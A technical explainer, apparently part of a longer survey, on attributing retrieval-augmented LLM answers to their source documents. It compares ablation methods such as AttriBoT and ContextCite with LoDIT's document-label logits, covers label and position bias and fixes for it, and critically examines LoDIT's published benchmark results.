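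This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Repeated facts could still cause errors, because AttriBoT may drop both AA and BB if each scores low on its own. If it keeps only AA, AA's sentence about the opening gets a high score in the shortened context, although removing that sentence from the original prompt would have changed very little.

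#### Borrowing a smaller model

The largest saving comes from running the removals on a smaller model of the same family. The 70-billion-parameter model writes the answer, and the small "proxy" model computes how probable that answer is with each sentence removed. The proxy doesn't need to be able to write the answer itself. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy correlated with the large model's at 0.94, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter proxy at 0.88. Because the amount of arithmetic is proportional to the number of parameters, these proxies reduce it by factors of about 9 and 70.

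These correlations are high, but a document's influence depends on the model, and the proxy is a different model. Suppose the large model remembers from training that the bridge opened in 1932 and the small one doesn't. Removing every document that gives the year would hardly change the large model's probability for the answer but would sharply lower the small model's. The proxy would then wrongly suggest that the large model's answer depended on the documents. Models of different sizes probably do differ in this way, because larger ones remember more facts.

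AttriBoT can reduce this risk by using the proxy only for pruning. It keeps the few sentences that the proxy ranks highest, then runs leave-one-out on those with the large model. This corrects the scores of the remaining sentences but can't recover one that the proxy ranked too low. HotpotQA prompts average about 41 sentences, and keeping the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten still missed about 15% of the sentences that mattered most to the 70-billion-parameter model.

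#### How much faster, and how much worse

The savings largely multiply because the shortcuts reduce different parts of the work. In the 100-sentence example, using a proxy 70 times smaller together with the paragraph step would in theory reduce the work by a factor of about 540. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of more than 300 times over exact leave-one-out, which made attributing an answer 30 times faster than generating it.

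Writing an answer took an average of 18 seconds of chip time on HotpotQA and 52 seconds on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers with prompts of about 4,100 tokens. A thirtieth of 18 seconds is 0.6 seconds. These figures are totals across all chips, and the large models ran on several at once, so a reader would have waited less than 18 seconds for a HotpotQA answer.

The comparison favors the small proxy because it sets a small model's scoring against a large model's writing. A system that already answers with an 8-billion-parameter model can save only a factor of about 8 by switching to a 1-billion-parameter proxy. The other shortcuts would still help it just as much.

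To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues ran exact leave-one-out on the large model, picked out the sources with unusually high scores, and checked how highly each faster method ranked them. With Llama, AttriBoT gave the best accuracy for the amount of computation it used on all three sets of questions, and it matched ContextCite with a small fraction of the computation. However, the test measured agreement with leave-one-out, which AttriBoT is designed to imitate and ContextCite isn't. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as the large model, the plain attention weights did surprisingly well and were more accurate than AttriBoT at a similar amount of computation.

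At a 300-fold speed-up, AttriBoT loses 10% in mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality. This loss is measured against human labels, which mark the sentences that support the answer. Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT's shortcuts reduced its agreement with these labels less than its agreement with the large model's own scores, so the loss is greater than 10% if the aim is to measure influence. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the proxy came from another model family, such as when Mistral 7B stood in for Llama.

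AttriBoT also has leave-one-out's difficulty with repeated facts, and Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the input first. Duplicates are easy to remove when a search returns the same page twice, but this is much harder with AA and BB, which share a date but little of their wording.

### How long the model's own citations take

The usual alternative is to have the model write citations as part of its answer. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) timed several ways of doing this, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On two sets of open-domain questions, asking the model to cite took about 3 seconds per question, as did using LongCite, a model trained to add citations. Adding a retrieval step brought the time to about 6 seconds, and having the model reason in writing before citing brought it to about 17.

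When both approaches used retrieval, citing during writing was faster than attaching citations afterwards on three of the four datasets. On scientific text, for example, it took 4.1 seconds rather than 10.1. Saxena and colleagues conclude that citing during writing is slower, but this result comes mainly from the 17-second method.

The times don't show how much delay the citations add, because they include writing the answer and there is no time for an answer without citations to compare them with. A marker such as "[1]" is a few tokens long and would take a few hundredths of a second to write at the rate estimated above. With the simplest prompt for citing during writing, the model also had to copy out every sentence it cited, which would take about 0.2 seconds for a sentence of 25 tokens. Most of the 3 seconds was therefore probably spent writing the answer.

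The methods in the study that add citations afterwards look for text that supports the answer, and they took 3.4 to 9.7 seconds on the open-domain questions. None of the study's methods removes a source to see what changes. By the table's estimates, leave-one-out on five short documents would add half a second to a 3-second answer, and running every combination would add about two seconds. Both are much faster than having the model reason about its citations in writing, and they measure influence directly. Sentence-level leave-one-out on a 100-sentence prompt would add 40 seconds, which few readers would accept.

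### When ablation is too slow

Ablation, then, is usually fast enough for a handful of short documents. The attribution can appear a second or two after the answer, while the user is still reading it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest running the removals only for answers that a user chooses to check.

Delay matters even less when nobody is waiting. Someone auditing 10,000 stored answers, each with a 100-sentence context, would need about 18 hours on one chip with ContextCite and about 110 hours with leave-one-out. That is a lot of computing but feasible, and dividing the work among several chips would shorten the time proportionally.

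Ablation is too slow when a system must attribute each sentence as it appears, treats single sentences from a long prompt as sources, and has few spare chips. Even when the delay is acceptable, ablation can require too much computation. A service that ran ContextCite on every answer would process about 16 times as many document tokens as it does for the answers alone. AttriBoT needs far less computation, but most of its speedup comes from measuring influence on a different model. The remaining option is to use evidence from the run that produced the answer.

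## Reading document-identifier logits while the answer is written

LoDIT builds on Llama 3.1, which computes about 128,000 logits for each token of an answer. A system normally discards these logits once it has chosen the token, but LoDIT keeps the few that belong to document labels and uses them to produce citations. The idea comes from search research, where label logits had already proved useful for ranking documents by relevance.

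### Ranking documents by their labels

Search systems often find candidate passages with a fast keyword method and then use a language model to reorder them by relevance. Usually, the prompt contains a question and several labeled passages, and the model writes out the labels from most to least relevant. In *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) asked only for the label of the most relevant passage, which they call setwise prompting. One forward pass gives a logit for each label, and sorting these logits ranks all the passages, so the model doesn't have to write any labels.

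The experiments used Flan-T5 models with 780 million to 11 billion parameters to reorder the top 100 passages from a keyword search. Each prompt held four passages. The system moved this window through the list in steps of two, five times, which took 245 calls to the model. On a set of web search questions from 2019, the smallest model took 54 seconds per question when it wrote out the ranking and 10 seconds when the system read the ranking from the logits. Reading the logits also raised ranking quality from 0.56 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. With the largest model, the time fell from 100 seconds to 37 and the quality rose from 0.66 to 0.70.

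Reading the logits is faster because writing out each list took about ten tokens, and every token needs its own step. The gain in quality is less certain. On eight other collections, the largest model averaged 0.483 with logits, slightly below its 0.493 with written lists.

Albarede and colleagues reason that if a label's logit tracks a document's relevance to the question, it may also track the document's contribution to the answer. This is a big leap because a setwise prompt asks for a label, which makes the labels some of the most likely next tokens, while in LoDIT the model is about to write a word like "opened" or "1932", and a label would make no sense there. A document can also be relevant without contributing to the answer. AA and BB are both relevant to the bridge question even if the model took the year from only one of them.

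### Marking the documents

LoDIT first gives each document one of ten labels, from AA, BB and CC up to JJ. Each label is a single token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so each document has exactly one logit to read. A label like "Document 12" would take several tokens, and the logit for "Document" would be the same for every source.

The labels also had to be rare in ordinary text. If one of the documents were about AA batteries, the logit for "AA" could rise simply because the word was likely to come next. LoDIT assigns the labels at random for each prompt, so the document on the bridge's history could be labeled AA in one prompt and HH in another.

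Vocabularies often contain one token for "AA" and another for "AA" with a space in front, and the two have different logits. The system must read the logit of the same version that it used in training. The paper's examples show the version with the space.

Albarede and colleagues tried three ways of attaching a label to a document:

- *Around the document:* the label appears before and after the whole text, with angle brackets like those in the code of a web page. They chose this format because models see a lot of code in training.
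- *Around each sentence:* the same, but for every sentence in the document.
- *Before every word:* "AA The AA bridge AA opened AA in AA 1932". They wanted to see whether repetition would raise the label's logit.

Labeling whole documents adds only a few tokens to each one, while labeling every word nearly doubles the length of the prompt. By the earlier estimates, labeling every word would increase the time to process five 150-token documents from 0.12 seconds to roughly 0.2. The extra delay is small, but the additional labels brought no benefit, as the simplest marking scored best after training.

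The model writes its answer as usual, with no request for citations in the prompt, and at each step the system copies the logits of the labels in use. For three documents and the five tokens of "It opened in 1932.", it copies 15 logits. When the sentence is finished, the system combines each document's logits and decides whether to cite that document.

### Favored labels and favored positions

A label's logit also depends on factors unrelated to the document's content. The model may score some label tokens higher than others regardless of what they stand for (token bias). It may also favor documents in certain places in the prompt, such as the first or the last (position bias). Most of the evidence for these biases comes from multiple-choice tests, where the labels stand for answer options instead of documents.

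*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested a 30-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on the full test was 53.1%. Moving every right answer to A raised this to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

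They then tried to separate the two biases. In one experiment they shuffled the labels, so that "B" could stand next to any option. In another they removed the labels and had the model choose the text of an answer directly. They measured how much the model's accuracy varied with the label or position of the right answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Most of its bias therefore came from the label tokens. Position mattered more for some other models, including the 30-billion-parameter Llama, which still had a pronounced bias without labels.

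Whether labels or order matter more can also vary by subject. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) changed the labels and the order separately for Llama 2 7B. In abstract algebra, the answers fluctuated on 59% of questions when the labels changed and on 26% when the order changed. In conceptual physics, the figures were 50% and 80%. The model got only 15% to 36% of these questions right, so many of its answers were probably guesses that any small change could alter.

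Newer models have the problem too. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), models had to choose the better of two chatbot answers. On one widely used test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same family as LoDIT's model, chose the same answer after the two were swapped in only 25% of cases. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model was mostly following the label or the position. The larger Qwen3-32B chose the same answer in 83% of cases.

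#### Changing the arrangement

One remedy is to run the model with several arrangements of the same documents and average the results. Rotating the documents through the labels takes one run per document, so five documents take 5 runs, while trying every order takes 120. Either method requires repeated runs, which reading logits was meant to avoid.

Zheng and colleagues' method PriDe does most of this work in advance. It assumes that a label's score is the sum of a part that belongs to the label and a part that belongs to the content. Suppose the three bridge documents rotate through the three labels, with these results at one step:

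| Arrangement | AA | BB | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | history, 2.6 | newspaper, 1.5 | timetable, -0.6 |
| 2 | newspaper, 2.1 | timetable, 0.0 | history, 1.4 |
| 3 | timetable, 0.6 | history, 2.0 | newspaper, 0.9 |
| Average | 1.77 | 1.17 | 0.57 |

Each document appears once under each label, so the differences between the averages must come from the labels and the positions that go with them. AA averages 0.6 higher than BB, and BB averages 0.6 higher than CC. In the second arrangement, the newspaper feature seems to outscore the history, 2.1 to 1.4. Subtracting each label's average gives 0.33 for the newspaper and 0.83 for the history, and the other arrangements give the same two numbers.

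PriDe estimates these advantages on a small share of the questions and then corrects all the others without extra runs. It divides each label's probability by an estimated prior, which is equivalent to subtracting on a logarithmic scale. For 1,000 questions with five options, estimating from 5% of them would take 1,200 runs in total, while rotating the options in every question would take 5,000. The estimates transferred reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

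#### Emptying the documents

Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, measure the bias with a single extra pass. Their method, CapCal, keeps the question and the labels but replaces every document with a placeholder. There is now no reason to prefer one label to another, so any preference that remains is bias. The corrected score for document d is

S(d) = P(d | documents) - α [P(d | placeholders) - 1/n]

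where n is the number of documents still to be ranked. The factor α grows with the model's uncertainty, because a model is more likely to fall back on its habits when the content gives it little to go on.

Suppose the model gives AA, BB and CC probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 with the real documents, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 with placeholders. If α is 0.5, AA's score falls to 0.37 and BB's rises to 0.42, so BB moves into first place.

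On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, CapCal raised average ranking quality on web searches from 0.50 to 0.55. It beat an average over ten shuffled runs on nine of ten test sets. On Qwen2.5-7B, the web search average barely changed, from 0.660 to 0.662, so a model of that size may have little bias of this kind.

Neither correction can be applied to LoDIT unchanged. PriDe and CapCal both deal with steps at which the model is choosing a label, but LoDIT reads the label logits at every token of the answer. AA's advantage may be different when the model is about to write "It" than when it is about to write "1932". CapCal's formula would also require rescaling the label probabilities to add up to 1, because they are all close to zero when an ordinary word comes next.

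### Training the label logits

LoDIT tries to remove the biases by training the model. The training set has 20,312 examples, each with a question, at least five documents and an answer whose correct citations are known. Albarede and colleagues added random documents to examples that had fewer than five. In roughly a quarter of the examples, the documents don't contain the answer and the model should refuse. The researchers deleted the citations from the answers' text, so the model learns to express them only through the label logits.

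The training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = 0.75 × L_answer + 0.25 × L_attribution

The answer loss is the usual one for language models: the negative log-probability of the correct next token. The attribution loss is the squared difference between each label's logit and a target value, added up over the labels. Both apply at every token of the answer. The targets are:

- 4 for a document that the correct answer cites;
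- 2 for a document that is in the prompt but that the answer does not cite;
- 0 for documents "randomly sampled from" the context;
- -2 for labels whose documents are not in the prompt.

The description of the 0 target is ambiguous, because every document in the context already has a target of 4 or 2. It may refer to the random documents that fill up short prompts. The scale would then run sensibly from cited documents to retrieved but uncited ones, then random filler, then unused labels. It could also be a mistaken description of documents sampled from the whole collection. Anyone reimplementing LoDIT has to choose an interpretation, but the choice probably has little effect on citations, because 0 and 2 are both below LoDIT's threshold of 3.

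The printed formula has a similar gap. It sums the attribution loss only over the documents that the correct answer cites, which would leave the other three targets unused. Presumably the sum is meant to include all ten labels.

Suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.98, and the logits at that step are 4.1 for AA, 3.9 for BB and 2.0 for CC, with the seven unused labels exactly at their targets. If the correct answer cites both AA and BB, the squared errors for AA, BB and CC are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and the weighted attribution loss is 0.005. If it cites only AA, BB's target is 2, its squared error is 3.61, and the weighted attribution loss is about 0.9. The weighted answer loss is 0.015 in both cases. Because the two losses are on different scales, a weight of 0.25 doesn't make attribution a quarter of the total loss.

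The logits also depend on which documents the annotators cite. In the example, BB contains the year, but if the annotator cited only AA, training lowers BB's logit. Because the annotations record which documents support a sentence, this training doesn't measure what the model would write if a document were missing.

The targets are the same for every token in a sentence. AA's target is 4 at "It" and "in" as well as at "1932". If a sentence gives the opening year from AA and then the ferry times from CC, the model should give CC a high logit from the first word, before it has written anything about ferries. It therefore learns something closer to predicting the citations of the whole sentence than to finding the source of each word.

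#### Why this should reduce the biases

Since LoDIT assigns labels at random, AA is no more likely than any other label to belong to a cited document. A model that always gave AA an extra 0.5 would miss its targets, so training should gradually reduce that advantage.

Random labels do less to prevent position bias. If the training prompts list documents in the order the search returned them, the correct answers will probably cite the first document more often than the fifth. The model can then lower its loss by favoring the first document, whatever its label. Shuffling the documents as well would remove this incentive.

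Even shuffling may not remove all the bias from a very small model. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to rank documents using shuffled examples, then applied CapCal to the trained model. Ranking quality on one test set rose from 0.61 to 0.66, so the training had left some bias behind. For RankZephyr, a larger model trained in a similar way, CapCal slightly lowered ranking quality on another test set, from 0.751 to 0.746. The RankZephyr result is more relevant to LoDIT, whose model has 8 billion parameters, but both results are about ranking rather than attribution.

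*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) describes a check that would also work for label logits. The check shuffles the documents many times and counts how often the document in each position ends up among the top k. With K documents and no position bias, each position's share should be about k/K. With five documents, for example, the document in each position should rank first about 20% of the time. Because the check only detects bias on average, a model could pass even if its ranking of the same documents changed a lot between shuffles, so the paper also measures how well the rankings agree.

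### From logits to citations

Once a sentence is complete, LoDIT counts the tokens at which a document's label had a logit above 3. It cites the document if these make up more than 75% of the sentence's tokens. The threshold of 3 is halfway between the target logits for cited and uncited documents.

Here are possible logits for the bridge answer, leaving out the full stop to keep the arithmetic simple:

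| | It | opened | in | 1932 | Tokens above 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4 | 3.73 |
| BB | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3 | 3.23 |
| CC | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.05 |

With four tokens, a document needs a count of more than 3 to be cited. AA has 4 and is cited. BB has 3 and is not, because its logit at "It" is 2.7, even though its logit is nearly as high as AA's at the one word that states the fact.

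The paper's formula uses a strict inequality, so BB, at exactly 75%, is not cited. Under the paper's wording, a document should contribute highly to "at least" a certain percentage of the tokens, so BB would be cited. This difference hardly matters in a long sentence, but it changes the result in a four-token sentence.

Other ways of combining the same numbers would also cite BB. If the required proportion is 0.5, a document needs more than two tokens above 3, and BB has three. BB's mean of 3.23 and maximum of 3.9 are both above the threshold. Albarede and colleagues tested the mean and the maximum as alternatives to their rule.

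The choice depends on what a citation is supposed to mean. Suppose a document had logits of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.5, standing out only at the year. Using the maximum would produce a citation, while using the mean (2.7) or either proportion would not. For someone who wants to know where the date came from, the maximum looks like the better rule. But it is more prone to false citations, because one stray high value anywhere in a long sentence is enough to produce one. The proportion rule suits LoDIT's training, which gives every token in the sentence the same target.

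If no document passes the rule, LoDIT replaces the answer with a standard refusal, on the grounds that an answer without a source is untrustworthy. So a threshold that is slightly too high can remove a correct answer.

### Why the scale has to be learned

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a second model could have logits that are all higher by 1 and still write the same answers with the same frequencies. Its logits for BB would be 3.7, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.9, all above 3, so LoDIT's original rule would now cite BB.

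Lowering all the logits by 1 instead would also leave the model's predictions unchanged, but AA's logits would be 2.6, 2.8, 2.4 and 3.1. Only one of these is above 3, so AA would lose its citation. No other document would pass either, so LoDIT would replace a correct answer with a refusal.

A fixed threshold is therefore meaningless unless something fixes the scale of the logits. Ordinary training does not fix it, because the answer loss is calculated from probabilities and is the same for all three versions of the model. In an untrained model, the common level of the logits could also differ between "It" and "1932", so counting tokens above 3 would confuse changes in the documents' scores with changes in that level.

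LoDIT's attribution loss fixes the scale because it uses the logits themselves. If the labels' logits are exactly on target and every logit then rises by 1, the answer loss stays the same, but each label now has a squared error of 1, so training pushes the logits back. After enough training, a value of 3 lies between the values the model learned to give cited and uncited documents. The scale would need checking again for another model or for the same model after further training, and perhaps for prompts that look very different from the training examples.

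Setwise ranking does not have this difficulty. Zhuang and colleagues argue that their method needs no calibration because the logits compare the documents in the prompt instead of measuring each one's relevance separately. This is true for a shift that affects all labels equally, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the order the same. But a bias toward one label can change the ranking, as the extra 0.6 for AA did in the rotation example.

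A citation rule could also use differences between logits. The unused labels are a natural reference point because LoDIT trains their logits to be at -2. Requiring AA's logit to be at least 5 above their average would correspond to a threshold of about 3, and a common shift would cancel out. Log-probabilities would also remove the shift, but a label's log-probability depends on how strongly the model favors the next word. AA's log-probability would fall if the logit for "1932" rose, even if AA's own logit stayed the same.

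### Who can read these logits

LoDIT requires the raw logits of particular tokens at every step, and training it requires access to the model's weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 has both. Users of a commercial model behind a web interface see only what the provider chooses to return.

Even after training, the document labels rank far below the most likely tokens. Albarede and colleagues illustrate LoDIT with a question about beef ribs and plot the 1,000 highest logits at the point where the model writes "rib". After training, the correct document's label ranked above the other labels but was still outside the top 1,000. This is good for the answer's text, since the model is very unlikely to write a label such as "AA" in the middle of a sentence. If the next word had a logit of 20 and "AA" had a logit of 4, the word would be about nine million times as likely.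 But a list of the most likely tokens will not include the label logits LoDIT uses.

The main commercial interfaces offer such lists. OpenAI lets developers request log-probabilities along with the answer. They can ask for 0 to 20 alternatives at each position, according to *openai responses options*, a file from a programming kit that links to OpenAI's documentation. For Google's Gemini models, the documentation of LangChain, a software library, gives a range of 1 to 20. The correct label in the beef example would have been missing even from a list of 1,000 alternatives.

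A threshold of 3 also could not apply to the values described in Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. They are log-probabilities, not raw logits, and log-probabilities are never above 0.

Setwise ranking has a better chance of working through these interfaces. Its prompt asks for a label, so the labels should be among the most likely tokens, and the top 20 are enough for a small set of documents. Access has improved since 2023, when Zhuang and colleagues noted that GPT-4 did not expose its logits at all.

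Access to log-probabilities may not keep improving. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, a developer reports that a newer Google interface lacks the older one's log-probability settings. An example response from GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's documentation has an empty list of log-probabilities, though this may only mean that the request didn't ask for them. Anyone building on a commercial model should first send a test request to the exact model and interface to check that the response includes log-probabilities for the document labels.

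## What the published tests of identifier logits show

Albarede and colleagues introduced LoDIT in an August 2025 preprint, which also contains the main evidence for it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for two passes over the 20,312 examples, then tested it on three standard question sets, with five retrieved documents per question. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, so a good answer covers several readings. QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists of names, and ELI5 has open-ended questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

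### Three scores and their average

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, designed the scoring scheme. It has three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- *Answer correctness:* the share of the correct claims available in the documents that the answer contains. If the documents contain three of the four correct claims and the answer gives two of those three, it gets 67 for that question. The final score combines the average over the questions the model answered with the average over all the questions it could have answered.
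- *Refusal:* how well the model distinguishes questions it can answer from the documents from questions it can't. A model that answered every ASQA question would get 39, and one that refused them all would get 26.
- *Citation groundedness:* whether the cited documents support each statement, and whether each citation is needed or relevant. An entailment model makes these decisions.

The overall score is the plain average of the three scores. Refusals matter a lot because the five documents don't contain an answer to 338 of the 948 ASQA questions, 705 of the 1,000 QAMPARI questions and 793 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions.

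Song and colleagues also developed Trust-Align, a way of training models to cite well and to refuse when they should. For their main comparison, Albarede and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the Trust-Align data to write citations in its answers. This model is the "citation writer" in the table.

| | Correctness | Refusal | Groundedness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, LoDIT | 61.52 | 68.35 | 82.69 | 70.86 |
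| ASQA, citation writer | 53.64 | 65.33 | 84.52 | 67.83 |
| QAMPARI, LoDIT | 31.73 | 69.24 | 41.91 | 47.63 |
| QAMPARI, citation writer | 10.69 | 68.83 | 51.05 | 43.53 |
| ELI5, LoDIT | 27.98 | 65.58 | 53.28 | 48.94 |
| ELI5, citation writer | 25.52 | 67.09 | 39.91 | 44.18 |

LoDIT has the higher overall score on all three datasets, and the differences are statistically significant. Its lead comes from citations only on ELI5. On ASQA and QAMPARI, its citations are worse, and it scores higher overall because its answers are better. On QAMPARI, its 21-point lead in correctness adds 7 points to the overall score, while its 9-point deficit in groundedness subtracts 3.

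### How strong is the citation writer?

The citation writer's correctness score of 10.69 on QAMPARI is suspiciously low. Song and colleagues got 33.85 with the older Llama 3 8B after similar training. Albarede and colleagues suggest that the base model explains the weaker results on this dataset, but LoDIT also uses Llama 3.1 and scores 31.73. Something may have gone wrong in the citation writer's training, or its lists may have been in a format that the scoring couldn't parse. With a correctness score of 33.85 and its other scores unchanged, the citation writer would have scored 51.24 overall and beaten LoDIT.

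Albarede and colleagues also include Song and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, labeled as Trust-Align, but the numbers they copied are for a weaker version trained only on example answers. The full method adds direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The fully trained model scored 69.23 overall on ASQA, 54.95 on QAMPARI and 44.87 on ELI5, so LoDIT is ahead on ASQA and ELI5 but well behind on QAMPARI. The full method's groundedness scores on the same datasets were 88.26, 58.77 and 50.24. On that measure, LoDIT trails by 6 points on ASQA and 17 on QAMPARI, and its lead on ELI5 shrinks from 13 points to 3.

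The citation writer was also trained only on Trust-Align, while LoDIT was trained on Trust-Align and two other collections, Hagrid and ExpertQA, which include human annotations of answers and their sources. Some of LoDIT's advantage may therefore come from the extra examples, and training a citation writer on all three collections would have shown how much.

LoDIT's refusal rule also makes it harder to tell where the gains come from. LoDIT replaces any answer that has no citation with a refusal, so a change in the label logits can affect all three scores. Song and colleagues point out that the correctness score tends to favor models that refuse less, because a refused question counts as zero if the documents contained an answer. Albarede and colleagues don't report how often LoDIT refused, so its higher correctness could reflect better answers, fewer refusals or both.

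### The comparison with MIRAGE

LoDIT's lead over MIRAGE in groundedness looks much larger, at 30 points on ASQA, 18 on QAMPARI and 14 on ELI5. MIRAGE, which uses gradients to trace context-dependent words back to the documents, scored 52.92, 23.70 and 39.47 on these datasets.

However, MIRAGE ran on a model that had no training for this task. Five of its six correctness and refusal scores are identical to those of plain Llama 3.1, which suggests that it only added citations to that model's answers. The untrained model scored 60.85 for groundedness on ASQA when it wrote its own citations, and the model trained to write citations scored 84.52. Training can therefore raise this score by about 24 points without label logits, which is most of the gap between MIRAGE and LoDIT.

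Qi and colleagues controlled for differences between answers in their own test on ELI5. They had a model write answers with citations, deleted the citations, and ran MIRAGE on the same text. With the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 and the model's own scored 30.6. With Llama 2 7B, the scores were much closer, at 27.6 and 26.0. Using the same answers is important because no method can find good citations for a sentence that none of the documents support. Running MIRAGE on the answers from LoDIT's trained model would have been a fairer comparison of the two methods.

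### Two accounts of one threshold

LoDIT cites a document if the document's label has a logit above 3 for more than 75% of a sentence's tokens. In their preprint's description of the setup, Albarede and colleagues say they chose the 75% on Hagrid's validation set, which is separate from the test questions, but they later say they optimized it on the Trust-Align test set. Choosing it on the test questions would give LoDIT an unfair advantage.

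In this case the advantage would be small. With a threshold of 25%, LoDIT's overall scores would be 69.19, 46.01 and 48.14, all higher than the citation writer's. On ELI5, a threshold of 50% would have scored slightly higher than 75%, at 49.16 against 48.94. The two accounts make the exact scores less certain, but they don't explain LoDIT's lead.

The preprint gives two overall QAMPARI scores for the version that labels every sentence, 42.27 in the main results and 39.39 in the component tests. It doesn't explain the 2.88-point difference, which is hard to dismiss because it is nearly as large as LoDIT's 3-point lead on ASQA. For the main version, which labels whole documents, the figures in the two tables agree almost exactly.

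### Groundedness is a test of support

Suppose LoDIT writes "It opened in 1932" and cites AA. The entailment model should find that AA supports the sentence, so the citation gets a full score. Citing BB, or both AA and BB, would also get a full score. Adding the ferry timetable CC to a citation of AA would lower the precision, because CC does not support the sentence. The score penalizes irrelevant citations but does not depend on whether LoDIT took the year from AA, BB or memory.

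Albarede and colleagues acknowledge that groundedness covers two of their three conditions for faithfulness but not the third, causal reliance. Yet they write that the label logit "captures an explicit causal influence" of a document on the answer, a claim that none of their scores tests.

Trinh and colleagues describe two standard ways to evaluate attribution. One is to remove the documents LoDIT cites and measure how far the statement's probability falls, and the other is to check whether the scores predict the effects of different removals. Albarede and colleagues report neither, although both would have taken little computation with five documents per question.

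Even as a measure of support, the score depends on the entailment model. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported an answer. No scorer was consistently among the best. On a scale where guessing scores 0.50, one entailment model scored 0.90 on a set of short claims but only 0.53 on a set of long answers. It scored 0.80 on another set of long answers, so length alone doesn't explain the low score.

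Ding and colleagues didn't include TRUE, the 11-billion-parameter entailment model that Qi and colleagues used on ELI5, and some of the other scorers did much better on the long answers. Still, LoDIT beats the citation writer in groundedness only on ELI5, whose answers are long explanations. Having people check a sample of those citations would make that result more convincing.

### What the latency test timed

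Albarede and colleagues also compared LoDIT's speed with that of a method they call "ablate – repeat", which runs the model once with the documents and once without them. These are the average times per question, in milliseconds:

| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoDIT | 403 | 227 | 376 |
| Ablate – repeat | 771 | 441 | 734 |

The second run almost doubles the time. But despite its name, this method is very different from the ablation methods described earlier. For each document k, at each answer token, it computes

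c(k) = log M(label k | no documents) - log M(label k | all documents)

where M is the model's output for the label token. At the word "1932", the score for AA shows how much the model's output for the *label* "AA" changes when all the documents disappear. An ablation method would measure how much the probability of "1932" changes when document AA disappears. Since the second run contains no documents, it contains no labels either, so the score partly reflects whether "AA" appears in the prompt at all.

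The formula also has problems as printed. It takes the logarithm of M, which the preprint defines as a logit. Logits can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so M presumably stands for a probability here. The subtraction also seems to be in the wrong order. If the documents make the label "AA" more likely, AA's score is negative, although a high score is supposed to mean a large contribution. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment used the formula as written, it would have tended to cite the wrong documents. The method's overall scores were 50.36 on ASQA, 26.53 on QAMPARI and 29.99 on ELI5, far below LoDIT's. They are weak evidence of how well real ablation works.

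The second run also takes much longer than it needs to. Albarede and colleagues describe the method as two generation processes, and the timings are consistent with that, but scoring a finished answer needs only one forward pass. By the earlier estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model, that pass would take about 20 milliseconds for a short question and a 100-token answer, whereas the second run added 368 milliseconds on ASQA. Albarede and colleagues note that parallel computing could reduce the overhead, but a single scoring pass would remove most of it even on one chip.

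The latency test didn't include ContextCite, leave-one-out or MIRAGE. LoDIT is almost certainly faster than all three because it needs no extra passes, but the test doesn't show by how much.

It also omits two more useful comparisons. One is with the time the same model takes to answer without attribution, which would show how much delay LoDIT adds. The other is with the time taken by a model trained to write citations. *C²-Cite* (2026), which presents such a model, notes that it also needs only a single run, so LoDIT would save only the time spent writing markers such as "[1]".

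The times are most useful for comparison with each other, because the researchers report neither the hardware nor the batch size. At the 8 milliseconds per token estimated earlier, 403 milliseconds is enough to write about 50 tokens, which is short for an ASQA answer, so the researchers may have used faster chips or processed several questions at once.

### How much the training contributes

Without the training meant to remove bias from the label logits, LoDIT's overall score fell by 22% on ASQA, 47% on QAMPARI and 39% on ELI5. The scores were 55.13, 25.13 and 30.01. With the other two ways of labeling documents, the drops ranged from 17% to 40%.

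The training reduces the model's preference for particular labels, fixes the scale of the logits, and teaches the model which documents annotators tend to cite. Any of these could help explain the result, which Albarede and colleagues see as evidence that removing bias matters. If the variant used the original Llama model throughout, as the description of "initial model-output logits" suggests, it also lacked training in how to answer and when to refuse.

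The scale alone could cause a large drop. If the untrained model's label logits are mostly below the threshold of 3, LoDIT refuses almost everything, and if they are mostly above it, LoDIT cites almost everything. Choosing a new threshold for the untrained logits would have shown how much of the drop was due to scale, but the preprint doesn't mention this test.

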